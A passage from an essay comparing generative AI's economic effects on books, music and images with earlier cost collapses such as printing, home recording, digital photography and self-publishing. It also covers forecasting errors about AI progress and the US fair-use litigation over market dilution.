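Forecasters also worried about the wrong people. The debate over downloading was mostly about labels and artists, and the one over e-books was mostly about publishers. The heaviest lasting losses documented were among craft suppliers such as Kodak and the vanity presses, which sold a service that customers no longer needed. The US government's projections for photographers were also wrong about who would lose, since they showed payroll jobs continuing to fall steeply when the decline had nearly ended.

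Timing was harder still to predict. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped design a school curriculum. His colleagues expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months, but the team took eight years. Kahneman had asked an experienced member of the team about similar projects, and the man recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years.

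Forecasts about culture have erred in both directions. Record companies' revenue took 17 years to recover, while self-published books went from none of the bestselling romances to over 40 percent of them in about five years. These examples don't establish a typical speed of change, and the scribes' late decline shows that a few calm years don't mean a group is safe.

### Forecasts of AI itself

Predictions about generative AI can also go wrong because the software improves. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

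| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
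| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd calculates that someone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

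Some forecasters instead predicted too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd's misses are also not fully independent of each other. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, so a single misjudgement could have caused several of his misses. Still, the typical forecast was too low, and by a wide margin in mathematics.

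This affects any conclusion drawn from today's models, and even more so those drawn from experiments on older ones. If software from 2024 sometimes matched trained writers in short passages, we shouldn't assume that later models won't be able to write long novels. Estimates of how many passable works AI can produce, and of how good the best will be, should therefore err on the high side.

The last row of the table is a reason to be more cautious about estimates of lost income. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right that it would not yet transform the economy. A better novel still has to reach readers who are willing to buy it. Someone who had foreseen how good AI music would be in 2026 could easily have overestimated its share of listening, which is still below 1 percent on Apple Music.

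### Four cases, or two

Even a perfect record of what happened after printing, home recording, digital photography and self-publishing would support only a loose forecast. People tend to remember technologies that caused alarm and then turned out well, such as videotape. They less often mention sound film, which put thousands of cinema musicians out of work within a few years of its arrival around 1930. People also remember forecasts selectively. They still repeat, as a joke, the complaint that new books would ruin literature, but they easily forget a scribe who correctly predicted the end of his trade.

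Film is another possible example, but it fits less neatly. According to Waldfogel's figures, quoted by Conversable Economist, American film-makers produced about 500 new features in 1990, 1,200 in 2000 and nearly 3,000 in 2010. Cheap digital cameras fit for cinema arrived only around 2005, but output grew about 9 percent a year in the 1990s and 10 percent in the 2000s, with no clear break that the cameras could explain.

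Music output rose after Napster while revenue fell, and the possible explanations have different implications for AI. Costs may have dropped faster than revenue, or many musicians may be willing to record for no money. Another possibility, which Waldfogel raised in 2017, is that some of the new work was a backlog of things people had made earlier but could not release. If falling costs were the reason, a further fall in revenue could still drive musicians out once costs stopped falling. That fall in revenue would matter less if musicians mostly record for pleasure. A backlog would run out after some years, but the number of self-published titles and music uploads kept growing into the 2020s, which is evidence against a backlog as the main explanation.

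Finally, the three digital cases are not independent. Napster, the iTunes Store, GarageBand, camera phones and the Kindle all arrived between 1999 and 2007, as fast internet connections spread, and the same recession then hit photographers, publishers and studios. Much of the evidence on quality and earnings comes from Waldfogel, so a flaw in his methods would affect several cases.

The evidence is much weaker if the three digital cases count as one. Suppose a pattern follows only half of all cost collapses. It would appear in four independent cases out of four only one time in 16, so finding it in all four would suggest that it is more common than that. With only two independent cases, it would appear in both one time in four.

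## Which patterns carry over to generative AI and where the comparison breaks

The table compares generative AI with the four earlier cases. An asterisk marks weak evidence, such as a rough proxy, a self-selected survey or an inference from theory.

| Case | Stage that became cheap | New works | Average quality | Best works | Rights-holding firms | Craft suppliers | Working creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
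| Printing | Copying | Copies 24 times the earlier trend in the 16th century; new works unknown* | Unclear* | Unclear* | None existed | Scribes' output peaked in the 1460s, then halved in ten years | Professors' pay rose*; most authors on sale were dead |
| Home recording | Fixing, then distributing | Steady growth to 2007*, then a flood in the streaming years | Unmeasured | No worse after 1999 | Labels lost a third of US revenue by 2008, largely to piracy | Famous studios closed, new ones opened | More musicians, lower average earnings* |
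| Digital photography | Fixing and copying | Flood | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Getty prospered | Kodak shrank from 145,000 employees to 17,000 | Payroll jobs down 22% in 2007–16; average earnings down about 40%* |
| Self-publishing | Copying and distributing | Self-published ISBNs up 29-fold in 14 years | Very likely fell* | Took a tenth of bestseller places by 2012* | Publishers' revenue held steady after 2012 | Largest vanity press lost half its output in four years | More authors, lower median income* |
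| Generative AI | Composing; also fixing, for images and music | New e-books up 2.4 times in three years; new stock images more than doubled | Fell for e-books, rose slightly for stock images | Top 100 to 200 e-books little changed* | Labels and agencies license to AI firms; too early to judge* | No data | Sales of human-made stock images down about 30%; output of human-written e-books steady |

### Output, quality and hits

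A flood of new work is the pattern most likely to carry over, and it has already reached e-books, stock images and streamed music. Earlier cases help explain why it came so fast. Output seems to surge when the last expensive stage of making and distributing a work becomes cheap. Musicians could record at home from 1979, but the clearest surge in songs came only in the streaming years, when anyone could also sell them worldwide. By 2022, copying and distribution cost almost nothing, so composing was the main cost left, and generative AI reduced it.

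Average quality is harder to predict. It fell for e-books by every available measure and very likely fell in self-publishing, but it rose a little on the stock site. This is probably in part because software could already make a usable picture of a tennis ball in 2023, whereas a book has to stay coherent for hundreds of pages. Average quality therefore seems likely to fall where AI lets people publish work they could not otherwise have finished, and less likely to fall where ordinary AI work already matches what buyers were getting.

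The evidence conflicts on whether hits come from small or amateur producers. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums nearly tripled in a decade, but only 1 percent of recent charting tracks were plausibly home-made. Blind tests and Amazon ratings also give opposite results for AI writing.

The conflict in music is smaller when we consider who made the hits. Most of the independent musicians on the charts had hired professionals, and Amanda Hocking had finished her novels before the Kindle let her sell them. Cheap distribution helped skilled people whom gatekeepers had refused. Generative AI offers those people less, because they could already finish a work and put it on sale. Its random long tail would have to come from people with good ideas who could not carry them out, or from skilled people who can now try many more ideas. Some works have already succeeded, including a novel written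 with heavy use of AI that brought in $643,000 in its first year, but none has yet reached the scale of *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

Incumbents were more likely to survive if they owned works than if they sold a single stage of production. Scribes sold copying, Kodak sold materials for recording images, and vanity presses sold printing, and all of them lost most of their trade. Recording studios did better because musicians still needed the engineers' skill. Record labels and publishers had controlled distribution, and they survived when it became cheap because they had old works to license and money to promote new ones.

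Working creators are paid to compose new work. None of the four earlier technologies, except perhaps the camera, directly made composing cheaper, so how creators fared in those cases is a poor guide to how they will fare now. Generative AI does make composing cheaper, which puts some creators in the position scribes were in when printing made copying cheaper.

### Composing itself becomes cheap

This is the most serious of the proposed differences from past collapses, because it suggests that creators will now suffer the losses that craft suppliers suffered before.

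Writers and artists sell more than the text or image itself. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California warned of a flooded market but thought the effect on memoirs unclear, since people read a memoir because of who wrote it. On the Chinese commissioning platform, established artists gained the most when prices collapsed. Composing, like recording, can be done to a passable or a competitive standard, and generating raw text cheaply does not yet produce a coherent novel.

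The comparison with past collapses seems to break for work that buyers treat as interchangeable, but much less so for work they want from a particular person. Earnings would test this better than counts of releases. Researchers could follow the same authors for five years, some in genres crowded with AI books and some in genres with few. If incomes fell well behind in the crowded genres, even for authors with loyal readers, then readers were mostly paying those authors for the writing itself rather than for who wrote it.

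### Output no longer depends on human hours

A novelist working alone might finish two books a year, so the number of novelists used to limit the number of novels. At Amazon's current limit of two e-books a week, about 12,400 accounts could publish as many in a year as the whole store added in 2022. Home recording is no precedent for this, because a band with a Portastudio still had to write and play every song.

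Readers still have limited time, however, and a work that nobody opens doesn't take sales from other works. Most works were already going unnoticed before AI. According to a figure cited by Pager and Priest, around 80 percent of artists on Spotify have fewer than 50 monthly listeners.

Mass-produced AI work can still clutter search results, and where a service pays creators from a shared pool, a fraudster can hide fake plays by spreading them across thousands of tracks. Generative AI removes the human limit on output, and a store could test how much this matters by publishing the share of sales, borrowings and plays that goes to accounts releasing more than any person could make by hand. If that share stays near zero after fraud is removed, the change matters mainly to the people who run the stores.

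### The tools learned from incumbents' own works

Unlike a four-track recorder, generative AI can't work without earlier works, and it gets better when those works are better. According to evidence in the *Kadrey* case, Meta's staff thought books were the best training material they could find. General readers liked GPT-4o's imitations of an author more after it was trained further on that author's complete works. Incumbents are therefore supplying their competitors with training material, mostly without pay.

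People who find this unremarkable reply that writers have always learned from other writers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) cites Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. Judge Alsup, who ruled on Anthropic's use of books two days before *Kadrey*, compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which he said could also produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria rejected that comparison because teaching a child to write doesn't let one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

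The origin of the training data may matter less to a market forecast than either side of the debate thinks, because a model trained only on licensed works could cause much the same flood of new material. The larger difference from the past is that today's authors may have a legal claim against AI companies, whereas scribes had none against printers.

#### What "market dilution" means

American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. An author suing over AI training can argue that the model harms that market because it might reproduce the book, because the author might lose licence fees for training, or because the model might produce so many books on the same subjects or in the same genre that the original sells less, even though none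 of them copies it. Lawyers call this last harm market dilution, which is separate from quality dilution.

In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* endorsed the dilution theory. The Office conceded it was entering "uncharted territory", according to *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a Houston Law Review article that calls the theory unconstitutional.

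The following month Chhabria rejected the authors' other two arguments. Meta's Llama model could reproduce no more than 50 words of any of their books, and treating the fee they could have charged for the disputed use as harm would be circular, because then every copyright owner would win. He thought copyright owners could often win such cases by arguing dilution, but these authors had barely argued it. They had not shown that Llama could write competing books, that such books competed with theirs, or how many sales they had lost. Meta's expert found no discernible drop in their sales shortly after one release of Llama.

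Chhabria also set a demanding test, which compares how authors fare with how they would fare if AI companies had not trained on copyrighted books, rather than if AI did not exist. The argument then has four steps, and existing evidence supports some better than others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted works makes a model better at producing rivals to them | Indirect: extra training on one author's books made imitations more popular |
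| People use models to release a flood of works | Strong for e-books, stock images and music uploads |
| The flood takes sales from human works | Good for stock images; suggestive for genre fiction, where revenue per human-written book fell in seven of eight genres |
| Human creators therefore make less | Mixed: fewer human-made stock images and illustrations, but no fewer human-written e-books |

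The legal theory depends on AI flooding the market with new works, which is easy to show, and on those works crowding out incumbents' works. The theory is weakest on training, because the studies of the stock site and Amazon measure what happened when AI work arrived, regardless of what the software had learned from. To decide whether training on incumbents' works is a real break from the earlier cases, someone would need to compare the sales of works from two similar models, only one of which had trained on copyrighted books.

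Chhabria guessed that well-known authors would be safe and that AI would hurt practical non-fiction, ordinary romances and "the next Agatha Christie". The number of new titles grew far faster in travel and self-help than in literary fiction, which fits part of that guess. The predicted harm to newcomers is the hardest part to test, because a novelist who gives up before publishing has no sales to track.

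#### The rulings and arguments since

None of the main rulings so far has found that a flood of AI works defeated a fair use defence. Alsup held that training was fair use but that Anthropic's use of pirated books was not, which led to one of the largest settlements in American copyright history, as *Training on Trial* (2026) reports. The first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use came in September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that it was not fair use for Ross to copy a legal publisher's case summaries to build a rival search tool. Ross's software only returned passages from existing court opinions, and some law firms had switched to it. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case",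 so the ruling offers little guidance about floods of AI works.

Two larger cases could address dilution directly. In California, a judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence at an October hearing over song lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. In New York, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting in early November for a ruling on OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

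The Justice Department filed its statement in the New York litigation and called Chhabria's analysis of market harm "deeply flawed". It argues that training and output are separate uses, and that training does not replace any work because it shows nothing to the public. It also argues that output that competes with a protected work without resembling it is lawful competition, because nobody owns a genre. The department says courts must weigh the technology's public benefits. The statement does not bind the court and is openly intended to promote the American AI industry.

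Matthew Sag, the law professor whose term "indirect substitution" Chhabria borrowed, takes a narrower position in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative harm to authors as a group, but that indirect substitution may count in some circumstances. This position seems closest to the evidence, because a photographer whose pictures of tennis balls compete with AI-generated ones can point to lost sales, while a famous novelist probably can't.

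The evidence can also weaken plaintiffs' claims. In the lyrics case, Universal's publishing arm is suing Anthropic. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that Anthropic quoted Universal as telling investors it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. That fits the tiny share of listening that goes to AI music. But Universal owns an enormous catalogue of old hits, so its revenue is a poor measure of how unsigned songwriters are doing.

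If courts do require licences, the money may not go mainly to individual authors. When Meta tried to license books, it found that individual authors usually held the training rights and no organization could license them collectively. The Justice Department predicts that fees would mostly benefit old media companies and shut out smaller AI firms.

### Quality keeps rising after release

Anyone using early data has to assume the technology will not change much, but models have changed a great deal since the experiments of 2023 and 2024. Chhabria raised the same problem when he asked whether lost sales would grow as models learned to write more like people.

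Earlier tools improved too. Home recording went from noisy cassettes to GarageBand in 25 years, and the first digital cameras were poor. Improvements also affect incomes only once they reach buyers. Listeners already struggle to recognize AI songs, yet these songs still get a tiny share of plays. The ratings gap between AI books and other books by the same author has barely narrowed.

This is still a strong reason to treat the present figures as a lower bound on what AI can do to a market. Comparing AI books with other books by the same author is the best way to watch for change, because it removes most of the difference between skilled and unskilled users. If AI books released in 2027 do as well as their authors' other books, conclusions from 2023–25 will no longer hold. If the gap stays near 30 percent while the models improve, weak prose was not the reason for it.

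### Filtering gets cheaper too

Erasmus complained that useful books lost their value in the flood of new ones, and sixteenth-century readers had few ways to sort through it. Software can now read the books that software writes. Suppose a store adds 300,000 e-books a month, each of 80,000 words. Reading them all would take about 10,000 people working full time. A model that read a million words for a dollar could read them all for $24,000. With software doing the reading, the flood might no longer burden readers.

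Removing bad books is easier than finding great ones, though. Record labels misjudged many songs they had heard, and predicting what people will like would be just as uncertain for a machine that reads books. Most filters today detect AI use rather than judge quality. Deezer doesn't recommend AI songs, even good ones, and Pangram misses nearly all passages from fine-tuned models, so the most careful AI writing gets through. For now, as Béchard argues in Scientific American, slop costs its makers almost nothing, but it takes up audiences' attention and leaves them doubtful.

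To test whether filtering has kept pace with the growing number of new books, researchers could take debuts that early readers rated highly and check whether they reach, say, 100 ratings as quickly as similar debuts did in 2021. If they take much longer, good books are getting lost, even if the bestseller list looks healthy.

### Years, not generations

After Gutenberg, it took about two generations for presses to print new writing in quantity. Béchard notes that cheap chapbooks and ballads circulated in Britain for the next 300 years, and that the hack writers of London's Grub Street, who built the first modern freelance economy, appeared only in the early 1700s. By contrast, yearly additions to Amazon's catalogue more than doubled in three years.

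How fast demand falls matters most to people in mid-career. In a trade where people work for 30 to 40 years, about 3 percent retire each year. If demand for their work falls no faster than that, the trade can shrink without forcing anyone out. Established illustrators on Pixiv cut their posts by 10 percent in six months. Posts don't measure employment, but if jobs declined at that pace, the losses would far outpace retirements.

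Speed distinguishes AI less clearly from the digital cases. Self-publishing transformed the list of bestselling romances in about five years. Some older changes were fast too. The United States had about 8,000 five-cent theatres by 1908, and scribes' output halved within a decade once it began to fall. The response has usually taken longer. Growth in streaming did not outweigh falling record sales until 2016, 17 years after Napster arrived, and courts are still deciding cases about AI models that their makers have since replaced. AI will probably bring losses quickly and compensating changes slowly, as Napster did. Tax records that follow the same people from year to year could test this by showing whether illustrators and translators are leaving their occupations faster than retirement alone would explain.

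### If composing was the barrier, and if attention was

Whether these differences change the outcome depends largely on what was holding people back before 2022. AI removes the obstacle for people who could not make the work they imagined, but it increases competition for those who made their work and could not find an audience.

| | If composing was the main barrier | If attention was the main barrier |
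|---|---|---|
| Top of the market | Newcomers using AI take a growing share of hits | Hits still come mostly from known names |
| Main winners | People with good ideas who lacked time or training | Famous creators, owners of old catalogues, and services that control recommendations |
| Main losers | Creators whose work buyers find interchangeable | Newcomers and lesser-known creators, who become harder to find |
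| Gain for audiences | Large, from unexpected hits | Small, from modestly used niche works |

Five years after the Kindle launched, self-published books held about a tenth of bestseller places, which is a rough benchmark for generative AI. If writing was the main barrier for books, authors who broke through with AI-written books should approach that share by the end of 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release. If their share is still below 1 or 2 percent, getting readers' attention was probably the main barrier, unless a better model has only just come out.

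The effect of generative AI probably differs by market. Buyers on the stock site search for something specific, and total sales rose by 13 to 82 percent, depending on the estimate, when the site admitted AI images. Orders for anime-style commissions more than doubled when prices fell. In those markets the cost of making a picture was holding sales back, so we should expect sales to grow while artists whose pictures are easy to replace suffer serious losses. Songs and literary novels look more like markets limited by attention, where the likeliest result is a vast supply that mostly goes unnoticed and little change among the most popular works. Genre fiction lies between the two. AI-heavy novels reached about a fifth of sales among newly self-published books by the second quarter of 2026, which is a substantial share.

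A court ruling in favour of authors would have less effect on how much people release than on who gets paid, unless it came with limits on output. Udio's settlement with Universal, after which users could no longer download their songs, shows that a licence can include such limits. If similar terms spread, labels and publishers would again decide which works reach an audience, and the composing forecast could be wrong even if many people had good songs to make.
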